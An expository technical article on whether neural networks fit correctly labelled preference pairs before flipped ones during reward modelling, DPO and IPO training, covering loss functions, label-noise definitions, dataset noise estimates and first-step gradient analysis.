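# Does the early-learning phenomenon hold for pairwise preference objectives?

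## Early learning and preference training: the background

The early-learning phenomenon is a pattern in how neural networks fit training data that contains wrong labels. The network first learns to predict the correct labels, often even for mislabeled examples. With more training it memorizes the wrong labels too, and its accuracy on new data usually drops. Researchers know the pattern mainly from image classification, where a simple way to limit the damage from wrong labels is to stop training before the network memorizes them.

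Early stopping could also be useful in preference training, which developers apply once a language model can produce fluent text. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and labels one as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. Some of these labels are wrong. Three common ways of learning from such comparisons are reward models, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Whether these methods fit the correctly labelled comparisons before the mislabelled ones directly affects how much early stopping can improve a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intended.

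### The phenomenon in image classification

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) gave a now-standard demonstration of early learning in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They randomly flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then trained a ResNet-34 (an image-recognition network with 34 layers) on the result and tracked its predictions for the mislabelled images. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, although training had never paired them with that class. Later, its predictions shifted to the wrong labels.

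Others had described this behaviour before 2020, when Liu and colleagues proved that it can occur without deep networks or image data. They used a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, with some labels replaced by random ones. At first, gradient descent improves the classifier's accuracy in predicting the true labels of the wrongly labelled points, because correct examples are the majority and dominate the early steps. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorizes every wrong label. This toy problem has only two labels, so it resembles preference data more closely than CIFAR-10 does.

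In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set. They replaced a fixed share of the labels (the noise rate) with random incorrect digits, and did ten training runs of 200 epochs (passes through the data) each at every noise rate. They recorded the recovered fraction, the share of mislabelled training images that the network assigns to their true class, and the memorized fraction, the share that it assigns to their incorrect label.

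| Noise rate | Recovered fraction at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy (mean epoch) | Memorized fraction reaches 10% | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% (5.6) | epoch 11.0 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% (4.9) | epoch 12.0 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% (4.1) | epoch 11.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% (3.1) | epoch 10.3 | 20.0% |

At every noise rate, the memorized fraction rose from 3% or less at epoch 5 to between 96% and 98% by epoch 200. Baygorrea and Gomes measured test accuracy against correct labels and found that it peaked between epochs 3 and 6, so the best time to stop training had passed before much memorization was visible.

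That moment was easy to find. One rule picked the epoch with the highest accuracy on 1,000 held-out images whose labels were as noisy as the training labels. Test accuracy at that epoch was within 2 percentage points of the best epoch's, while training to the end left it 12 to 66 points lower than the best. The experiments used small images and artificial label errors, and Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions accordingly. Even so, the results help explain why people hope for the same from preference data.

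The order can also reverse. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition, where the task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. At the very start of training, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones. This happened with four optimizers, and also on MNIST with a three-layer network.

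The conflict with the perceptron results may be smaller than it looks. Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every update, so one of their epochs is a single step. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256 images and took their first measurement after one epoch, or about 235 updates. A brief early lead for the wrong labels could begin and end within that first epoch, before they measured anything. A few hundred updates may be a large part of a short preference-training run.

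### Preference pairs and their losses

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one labelled as chosen ($y_w$, for "win") and one as rejected ($y_l$, for "lose"). A pair is flipped if its label reverses the true preference, and the noise rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of flipped pairs in the dataset.

Most methods for learning from pairs start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities. Give each response a score $r$. The probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

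$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when the preferred response scores 1 higher, and 95% when it scores 3 higher. For a labelled pair, the margin $z$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.

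A reward model learns the scores directly. In the usual method, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), developers take a language model, add one linear layer that outputs a single number, and train the resulting model to make the observed labels probable. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(z)$. In a separate stage, they use reinforcement learning to tune the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model.

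DPO merges the two stages. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best model under that penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a margin that anyone can compute from the language model itself. Call the model in training $\pi_\theta$, and let $q(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. Then

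$$z = \beta \big( \log q(y_w) - \log q(y_l) \big).$$

DPO puts this margin into the same loss, $-\log \sigma(z)$.

That loss keeps falling as $z$ grows and never reaches a minimum, a weakness that matters for noisy data. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a pair where 80% of people would prefer one response. If a dataset holds only one or two judgements of that pair and they all agree, the ideal margin is infinite, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model stops restraining the policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. They mention early stopping as one way to curb this overfitting, but they prefer to change the loss.

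Their replacement, IPO, gives every pair the same finite target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) writes the loss as $\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$, where $h = z/\beta$ is the margin before scaling. Multiplying by $\beta^2$ gives $(z - 1/2)^2$, the form in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025). This changes the effective step size but keeps the minimum at $z = 1/2$. The loss increases equally on either side of that point.

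All three methods therefore minimize the average of some function $f$ of one margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,[f(z)], \qquad f(z) = -\log\sigma(z) \ \text{(reward models, DPO)}, \qquad f(z) = (z - \tfrac12)^2 \ \text{(IPO)}.$$

This formulation follows *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which treats preference learning as ordinary two-class classification. (Its IPO target is 1 instead of 1/2, which is equivalent to choosing a different $\beta$.) The paper requires $f$ to slope downward at zero, so training at first pushes every margin in the direction of its label, which is the wrong direction for a flipped pair.

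The margin in the true order, $m$, is the better response's score minus the worse one's. A correct pair contributes $f(m)$ to the loss and a flipped pair contributes $f(-m)$. Suppose the model cannot tell which pairs are flipped and must give them all the same $m$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs are flipped, the average loss is $(1-\varepsilon) f(m) + \varepsilon f(-m)$, which is minimized at $m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ for the logistic loss and at $m = \frac12 - \varepsilon$ for IPO. With 20% of pairs flipped, these margins are 1.39 and 0.3. Both margins are positive for any noise rate below one half, so under either loss the model does best by ranking all the pairs correctly, but with less confidence than if no pairs were flipped. To memorize a flipped pair, the model has to use details that distinguish that pair from the others, and large language models have plenty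 of capacity for that.

### How pairs differ from classes

An image classifier can assign a mislabelled picture to a class that is neither the true one nor the labelled one. In the perceptron runs with 80% noise, up to 36% of the mislabelled digits were in this state at one point. A preference pair has only two possible orders, so a model that has not memorized a flipped pair has recovered it. The memorized and recovered fractions therefore sum to one (ties aside), and a model that guesses gets 50% on each. A recovered fraction of 55% is barely better than chance for pairs, though it would be impressive for mislabelled photographs in ten classes.

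The two-way choice also makes memorization harder to measure. Baygorrea and Gomes define a chance level for the memorized fraction as the value it would take if predictions did not depend on which examples carry wrong labels. With errors spread evenly over nine wrong digits, this was about 2% or less after one epoch. For pairs, it equals the model's ordinary error rate. A reward model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly and has memorized nothing will still agree with the wrong label on about 30% of the flipped pairs. Memorization is visible only when the recovered fraction on flipped training pairs drops below clean accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly.

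Baygorrea and Gomes encountered a version of this problem. In some extra runs, every wrong label was the next digit up, so each image had only one possible wrong label. At 40% noise, the chance level after one epoch was 19%. The raw memorized fraction appeared to begin rising sharply at epoch 1.8, but after correction for chance, the sharp rise began at epoch 6.9.

Noise rates are not directly comparable between classification labels and preference pairs either. With 40% of MNIST labels replaced evenly, an image's true digit is still 13 times as common a label as any particular wrong digit. With 40% of preference pairs flipped, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by three to two. At 80% noise, the true digit is still the most common label for its images, which is how the perceptron could recover 83% of the true digits. A model trained on preference data with 80% of pairs flipped would learn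 the opposite preference, so the lower half of the table above has no counterpart for pairs.

DPO and IPO normally begin with $\pi_\theta$ as an exact copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both logarithms in the margin are then zero, so every pair in the dataset has a margin of zero, whether its label is correct or flipped. A reward model has a fresh output layer instead, and it starts with whatever small margins that layer produces. Im and Li count a pair as correctly ranked only if its margin is above zero, so an untrained DPO model scores 0% accuracy, then jumps after the first update because the ties are broken.

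When there is no suitable starting model to copy, Rafailov and colleagues advise training a reference model on the chosen responses alone. On noisy data, this step teaches the model the wrong responses from the flipped pairs before preference training changes any margins.

The margin measures change from the reference model, so a positive margin does not guarantee that the trained model favours the chosen response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes this explicit for IPO, where the target for each pair is the reference model's own log-ratio plus a constant, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 8 on the log scale, a perfectly trained IPO model still favours it by 3.

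The ResNet and the perceptron had to learn everything from their noisy labels, but a language model with zero margins may already represent, from pretraining, much of what separates a helpful answer from a poor one. This should make correct pairs easier to fit. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since a high recovered fraction early in training might reflect pretraining more than anything the model learned from the correct pairs. A fair test compares the trained model with a measure of what it could already tell apart, such as the starting model's own ranking of the same pairs.

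### Three claims to keep apart

Talk of "early learning" in preference training tends to run three claims together. They need different evidence, and one can hold while another fails.

The **order claim** is that training fits correct pairs before flipped ones. Testing it requires flipping known pairs on purpose and tracking them through training. The claim gains support if the recovered fraction climbs well above 50%, keeps pace with clean accuracy for a while, and falls only later as the model memorizes the flipped labels. It fails if, from the first steps, the margins of flipped pairs grow toward their wrong labels as fast as the margins of correct pairs grow toward their right ones. That would be the preference version of what Liu and Lu saw. A run that ends before any memorization shows only the early phase, so it can't establish whether a late one would follow. Such runs are common,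 as Im and Li point out that developers often fine-tune large language models for a limited number of steps to avoid overfitting.

The **peak claim**, that clean accuracy rises and then falls as the model memorizes flipped pairs, does not follow from the order claim. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on four-digit addition with 5% wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the true sum for nearly all the mislabelled problems. After step 5,000, they began to memorize the wrong sums, and eventually memorized almost all of them. The models learned in the order the early-learning account predicts, but their accuracy on new problems did not fall and finished near 100%. Du and colleagues expect generalization to collapse at higher noise rates, so the result may not carry over to data with many more errors.

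A peak can also have another cause. In a controlled setting, Tang and colleagues found that the quality of a model's responses rose and then declined during preference training, with every loss they tried. They read this as over-optimization, in which the model keeps increasing its learned reward after that reward has stopped tracking true quality. Supporting the peak claim therefore requires a comparison run on unflipped pairs. Clean accuracy should fall further in the noisy run, and the extra fall should come as the memorized fraction rises. The claim is wrong for that setting if clean accuracy holds steady while the model memorizes flipped pairs, or if it falls just as far in the comparison run.

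The **safeguard claim** is that stopping near the peak reliably yields a model with the intended preferences. It is the claim that matters for alignment, and the most demanding. A developer has to find the stopping point without a large set of correct labels. The stopped model has to write the intended kind of response, not just rank pairs correctly, even on rare but important prompts that barely affect an average. Early stopping also has to work for the mistakes people really make. If annotators consistently favour, say, the more flattering answer, the flipped pairs share a pattern that a model can learn as early as any other. Such errors are instance-dependent noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends on what the pair contains. Because the claim is that early stopping works reliably, one realistic kind of error that the model learns before the peak is enough to refute it,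 however well early stopping works on labels flipped at random.

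## What counts as a wrong preference label

Calling a pair flipped assumes that a true preference exists. A handwritten digit has a true label because the writer meant to write a particular digit, but with two replies to the same question, there may be no true preference, or people may disagree about it for good reasons. Doubtful labels fall into five cases, and only some of them allow a meaningful test of early learning.

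### Five cases

A *random flip* is a labeling error that doesn't depend on the content of the pair. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons between an assistant's replies, one user asks whether the assistant approves of littering. The chosen reply disapproves and suggests a bin, while the rejected one expresses indifference. If the annotator had clicked the wrong button, the dataset would have recorded the indifferent reply as the better one. Experimenters create such errors on purpose. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swapped the two responses in each training pair independently, with a fixed probability of up to 30%.

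With *instance-dependent noise*, the chance of an error depends on the content. For example, annotators will misjudge a pair of long explanations of a tax rule, one with a mistake in its ninth paragraph, more often than the pair about littering. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) expect more errors when responses are long or hard to understand.

In a *near-tie*, neither reply is reliably preferred. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reprints an HH-RLHF pair about making pizza at home. The chosen reply explains how to knead dough, and the rejected one recommends shop-bought dough with good toppings. The opposite label would be about as easy to defend. A single annotator can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello"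 and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

A *systematic error* is one that annotators share, so hiring more of them does not remove it. In a typical pair, one answer is fluent but has an invented citation, and the other is plainer but correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotators' preference for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) found invented citations and wrong dates in top-rated responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset. They suggest that raters reward fluency and good formatting.

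A *sincere minority preference* is not an error. Most users may like a detailed answer that a few find too long, and those few are right about what they want. Methods for handling noise can still treat them as unreliable. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to those who score low. On MultiPref, a dataset with many annotators, this affected a sizeable tail of them. Some may have been careless and others may have had different tastes, and the two groups can't be told apart by their low scores.

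Real pairs can be hard to classify. In another HH-RLHF example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence. The reply labelled as better recommends a secure, little-known location, and the other refuses. In a third, the reply labelled as better gives advice on burgling a neighbour, and the other avoids the request. These labels look like mistakes, and some may be, but they could also reflect how annotators interpret "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues note that it can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, depending on the annotator. An annotator who takes it to mean actionable could prefer the advice on hiding evidence every time, and so pass any test of consistency. If many annotators read the word that way, the labels will be systematically wrong for a developer who wants refusals.

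Zhang and colleagues call these pairs "non-robust", but that doesn't show that their labels are wrong. The non-robust category is the half of the dataset with the highest average training loss, so it also includes correctly labeled pairs that are merely difficult.

### How noisy are public datasets?

Papers often repeat that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. The figure goes back to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected it from earlier studies. Those studies measured how often a labeller disagreed with a reference judgement, which was 19% to 37% of the time for crowd workers on a set of chatbot questions and 21% to 27% for reward models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. These rates measure labeller error, not the share of flipped pairs in any published dataset, although Zhang and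 colleagues reprint them as dataset noise rates. Zhang and colleagues also seem to have copied one figure incorrectly, since they give 35.5% to 41.9% for SHP, a Stanford dataset of comparisons, where Gao and colleagues give 26.3%. The higher range resembles Gao and colleagues' entries for a dataset from Meta.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, checked five preference datasets with Cleanlab, software that flags an example when a classifier's predictions conflict with its label. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP.

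Pan and colleagues label responses individually, so their figure for SHP does not mean that nearly half of its pairs are flipped. Their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that every chosen reply was labeled good and every rejected reply bad. A decent reply would then be labeled bad if it lost to a better one, and a poor reply would be labeled good if it beat a worse one. An accurate classifier would contradict many of these labels even if annotators had ordered every pair correctly. The three datasets with low figures include ratings for individual responses, which may explain much of the gap.

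Other methods give different numbers for the same data. Song and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare HH-RLHF pairs with similar pairs whose labels seemed to conflict with theirs. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) derives a contamination rate from a noise-tolerant version of DPO. For UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's scores, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports how often people and a separately trained reward model each agreed with the recorded order.

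| Dataset | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 15% | Random training pairs whose label a language model faulted (Song and colleagues) |
| HH-RLHF | about 25% | Contamination rate from noise-tolerant DPO (*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*) |
| HH-RLHF | 39% | Single responses that Cleanlab flagged (Pan and colleagues) |
| UltraFeedback | 6% | Single responses that Cleanlab flagged (Pan and colleagues) |
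| UltraFeedback | about 25% | Disagreement with a separate reward model (*When Data is the Algorithm*) |
| UltraFeedback | 32–41% | Disagreement with people (*When Data is the Algorithm*) |

The estimates vary so much partly because a second opinion has errors of its own. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, a judge errs at rate $\delta$, and the two kinds of error are independent. The judge then disagrees with the labels at the rate

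$$D = \varepsilon(1-\delta) + \delta(1-\varepsilon).$$

A judge who is wrong a quarter of the time will disagree with a quarter of the labels in a perfect dataset, so the disagreement rate is not the same as the rate of wrong labels. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, found that humans and language models agreed on 57% to 76% of TL;DR pairs, and took this to mean that roughly 25% to 45% of labels were noise. If both sides are equally error-prone and err independently, those agreement rates imply an error rate of only 14% to 31%. But if the annotators and the judge share a bias, such as favouring longer answers, they will agree on some wrong labels, and the estimate will be too low.

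In Song and colleagues' audit of the HH-RLHF test set, the number of confirmed label errors depended on the judge. Gemini confirmed 191. When the researchers added two models from other companies, at least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. Careful human annotation reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working with a language model re-annotated pairs that already had human-verified labels. The new labels matched 87% of the verified ones on objective tasks and 77% on subjective tasks.

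HH-RLHF is probably noisier than most preference datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped extra labels at random and found that reward models trained on HH-RLHF drifted toward 50-50 predictions sooner than those trained on most of the other datasets. This test doesn't need a second judge to check the labels, but it doesn't estimate what percentage of them are wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) points out that preference data has no ground truth, so nobody can measure how many bad labels a cleaning method misses or how many good ones it discards.

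### Three formal models of noise

Theory needs a precise account of how errors arise. Im and Li define two. In *ε-mislabelled* data, every label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$, which is the random flip from above. In *ω-uncertain* data, errors depend on how close the two responses are. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the label favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)}{\omega}\right).$$

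With $\omega = 1$, a pair whose true rewards differ by only 0.2 gets the wrong label 45% of the time. A larger $\omega$ moves the error rate for every pair closer to 50%. This model is reasonable for near-ties, provided that the true rewards do differ slightly.

At $\omega = 1$ the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which reward modelling and DPO assume. Some "wrong" labels are therefore expected under that assumption. Gao and colleagues simulated labellers with the same formula, using a large reward model as the truth. In their settings, $\omega = 1$ falls between the values that produced 20% and 25% wrong labels for TL;DR, and between those that produced 25% and 30% for HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. So a labeller who behaves just as DPO assumes could appear to have a noise rate within the often-quoted range.

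Gao and colleagues also found that random flips, ω-type errors and Gaussian errors in the reward were about equally harmful at equal noise rates. All three scatter evenly around the true reward, and none favours a feature such as length, so the result does not apply to systematic errors.

Xu and colleagues model instance-dependent noise in two steps. An annotator first labels the pair according to a true preference, and then something outside that preference, such as distraction or tampering, may flip the label. Let $p$ be the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded label before any flip, and $\varepsilon_x$ the flip probability for this particular pair. The probability of seeing that label is then

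$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p).$$

Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO) trains the language model to make the observed labels likely under $\tilde p$. At the same time, it trains a small logistic regression to predict $\varepsilon_x$ from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards.

This changes how hard each pair pulls on the model. In DPO the pull is proportional to $1-p$, so a label that the model finds implausible pulls hardest. FA-DPO multiplies this by

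$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x}.$$

If the model gives a label a probability of 0.1, the label's weight is 0.9 in DPO but about 0.11 in FA-DPO with $\varepsilon_x = 0.3$. The FA-DPO weight is zero at $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ and negative above that, so training then pushes against the recorded label. Two earlier noise-tolerant variants, cDPO and rDPO, assume one flip rate for the whole dataset, and each shifts all pairs' weights by the same constant. At a flip rate of 0.3, this label's weight would be 0.6 in cDPO and 1.65 in rDPO.

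FA-DPO can't identify the true preference from labels alone. If we replace the true preference probability $p$ with $1-p$ and the flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ with $1-\varepsilon_x$, the observed label probability $\tilde p$ stays the same. A dataset in which flattering answers usually win could come from people who like flattery, or from people who dislike it but whose labels are usually flipped. Xu and colleagues need further assumptions to choose between these explanations. One of them is early learning, which they assume rather than test when they start by fitting the flip predictor to the language model's early judgements.

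Instance-dependent noise becomes systematic error when $\varepsilon_x$ exceeds 0.5, because most labels for that kind of pair are then wrong. Suppose 70% of the labels are wrong on some recognizable kind of pair. By the formula from the previous section, the logistic loss for those pairs is lowest at a margin of $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, which ranks the worse response higher. If such pairs make up a tenth of the dataset, they add only 7 percentage points to its noise rate, so a model can learn the wrong preference for an entire category from data that looks fairly clean on average.

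### A hard case from mathematics

Mathematics seems to avoid these difficulties, because a final answer is either right or wrong. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, used this to test what DPO learns from correctness. They had one model, Nemotron-4B, write solutions to 3,500 problems. From these they built four training sets, each with a different kind of pair: a correct solution chosen over an incorrect one, two correct solutions, two incorrect solutions, and an incorrect solution chosen over a correct one. They then trained a larger model, Nemotron-8B, on each set.

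If the final answer defines the true preference, every pair in the last set is flipped, yet training on these incorrect-over-correct pairs still improved the model's mathematics scores. The untrained model scored about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks, and the four trained models scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Of the four, the model trained on conventional correct-over-incorrect pairs scored highest, and the one trained on pairs of two incorrect solutions scored lowest. On science and other technical questions outside the training data, the model scored 57.3% after training on correct-over-incorrect pairs and 56.6% after training on incorrect-over-correct pairs.

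Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. By that standard, a solution that is sound until an error in the last line can be better than one that reaches the right answer through muddled steps, so some incorrect-over-correct pairs have the right label. This is plausible, but since every set helped, part of the gain may simply come from DPO training on mathematical solutions, whichever one the label favours. Training on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels would help separate the two explanations.

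The benchmarks also measured how well the models solve problems, not how they rank solutions. A model could learn to prefer incorrect solutions in the training pairs and still solve more problems, so the experiment doesn't contradict the expectation that a model trained mostly on flipped pairs learns the reversed ranking. It does show that a label can be wrong by one reasonable criterion without harming the ability people care about. Anyone who calls a pair flipped therefore needs to name the criterion and measure accuracy by it.

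### Where the early-learning question is well posed

The question is clearest for random flips added by an experimenter, who knows which labels changed. It also makes sense for instance-dependent noise with a flip rate below one half, if a trusted source supplies the true order. In that case, the recovered fraction needs to be computed separately for each kind of pair, because high recovery on easy pairs can hide a group whose wrong labels the model memorized early.

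If neither response in a near-tie is better, the pair has no true order to recover, and including it only pulls the recovered fraction toward 50%. A minority preference doesn't count as a wrong label either. Researchers can study whether training fits the majority's preferences first, but that is a separate question about whose preferences the model learns.

Systematic errors allow a proper test if correctness is judged by something outside the annotations, such as a fact-check. But correct labels are not in the majority on the affected pairs, so the usual reason to expect early learning does not apply.

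Even when experimenters flip labels deliberately, they start with data that already contains errors. Suppose 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong and an experimenter flips a random 20% of all pairs. By the disagreement formula above, 29% of the labels are now wrong, but 15% of the flipped pairs are now correct. A model that ranked every pair in its true order would have a recovered fraction of 85%, and its measured clean accuracy would also be 85% if the test labels were equally noisy. Both numbers are too low by the same amount, so a gap between them can still indicate memorization.

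## Why the first training steps favour correct pairs, and when they do not

When labels are flipped at random, a short calculation shows why training should fit the correct pairs first. The result depends on the size of each pair's gradient and on how closely the gradients of different pairs align.

### The first step

Let $m_i$ be the margin of pair $i$ in the true order, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ if its label is correct and $-1$ if it is flipped. The labelled margin, which enters the loss, is then $s_i m_i$. With $N$ pairs, one step of gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the direction

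$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(s_i m_i)\, s_i \nabla m_i, \qquad w(z) = -f'(z).$$

Here $\nabla m_i$ is the change in parameters that raises the margin of pair $i$ fastest. The factor $w$, the pair's pull, is $\sigma(-z)$ for DPO and reward models and $1-2z$ for IPO.

DPO and IPO start with every margin at zero, so every pair has the same pull: 1/2 in DPO and 1 in IPO. A flip changes only the sign $s_i$. Under random flips that sign averages $(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon$, so

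$$\text{expected first step} = (1-2\varepsilon) \times \text{clean step},$$

where the clean step is the one that the same pairs would produce if every label were correct. With 20% of pairs flipped, the model moves 60% as far in the same direction. With 40% flipped, it moves 20% as far.

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes the noisy gradient at any stage of training as a weighted sum of the gradient for the correct label, with weight $1-\varepsilon$, and the gradient for the reversed label, with weight $\varepsilon$. It calls the difference between the noisy and clean gradients the gradient bias. At zero margins, the two gradients in the sum are exact opposites, so the bias shortens the step without changing its direction. Once the margins grow, the bias can also change the direction.

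A real training step uses a small batch, which can differ from the average. In a batch of eight pairs, flipped pairs outnumber correct ones about 1% of the time at a noise rate of 20%, and 17% of the time at 40%. Flips weaken the common direction but don't shorten each pair's gradient, which makes the common direction harder to detect. At noise rate $\varepsilon$, compensating takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%.

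The disturbance from flipped labels becomes relatively larger as a model grows confident. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows this for a logistic model whose labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$. If $q$ is the true probability of a positive label, the average squared gradient is proportional to $(1-4\varepsilon)\,q(1-q) + \varepsilon$. Flips don't change this average at $q = 0.5$, but at $q = 0.95$ a flip rate of 20% makes it more than four times as large.

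A step in the clean direction doesn't guarantee that a given flipped pair recovers, because that pair also pulls its own margin the wrong way. The other pairs can outweigh it only if their gradients overlap with its own. The overlap across a dataset is

$$R = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_i \nabla m_i \right\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \nabla m_i \rVert^2}.$$

$R$ equals $N$ if all the gradients are identical, is close to 1 if they are unrelated, and is 0 if they cancel out. Suppose the gradients have similar lengths, and count the size of a pair's effect on its own margin as 1. On average, the other pairs then add $(1-2\varepsilon)(R-1)$ to each true-order margin. A correct pair also adds 1 to its own true-order margin, while a flipped pair subtracts 1. This leads to three outcomes.

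| Overlap $R$, with 20% of pairs flipped | Average movement of flipped pairs in the first step |
|---|---|
| Above 2.67 | Toward the true order |
| Between 1 and 2.67 | Toward their wrong labels, but more slowly than correct pairs move toward their right ones |
| Below 1 | Toward their wrong labels, and faster than correct pairs move toward their right ones |

In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, $R$ exceeds 2.67 once the average cosine between two pairs' gradients is above about 1/6,000. Even very weak alignment between gradients is therefore enough for the correct majority to move the model towards the correct order on the flipped pairs too.

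### A newly initialized scoring head

Reward models start differently because their output layer, or scoring head, is new. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a replication of an early summarization project, draws the head's weights at random with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the head's input vector.

The resulting margins need not be tiny. Im and Li measured the final vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, which have 4,096 entries, on a set of short statements and found an average length of 140 and an average cosine of 0.96 with their mean. If two responses differ about as much as two of those statements, the random head gives their margin a standard deviation of about 0.9. A pair one standard deviation from zero then has a pull of 0.29 if its margin is positive or 0.71 if it is negative, instead of 0.5.

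So the pairs do not start with equal weight, but the inequality has no connection with which labels are wrong. Averaged over random flips, a pair pulls its true-order margin upward with strength

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon.$$

A random head is as likely to start a pair at $m$ as at $-m$, and $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$ average to 1/2, so the average pull over many random heads is $\frac12 - \varepsilon$, the same as in DPO. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ still holds on average for the head's own weights, although any single head distorts the first step somewhat.

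The rest of the network receives its gradient through the head, so a randomly initialised head makes the network's first updates partly random. Initialising the head at zero avoids this. All margins then start at zero, as in DPO, and the first step changes only the head. In that case, early learning depends at first on whether a linear head can separate better from worse responses using the pretrained model's existing representations.

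### Where the shared margin stalls

After the first step the pulls are no longer equal. In the simplest case all pairs share one direction, so they all have the same true-order margin $m$. The average pull on it is

$$\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad 1 - 2\varepsilon - 2m \ \text{ for IPO}.$$

Both expressions start positive and fall to zero where the average loss from the background section is lowest, at a margin of $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $\frac12-\varepsilon$ for IPO. The shared margin stops growing at these values, which are 1.39 for DPO and 0.3 for IPO when 20% of pairs are flipped.

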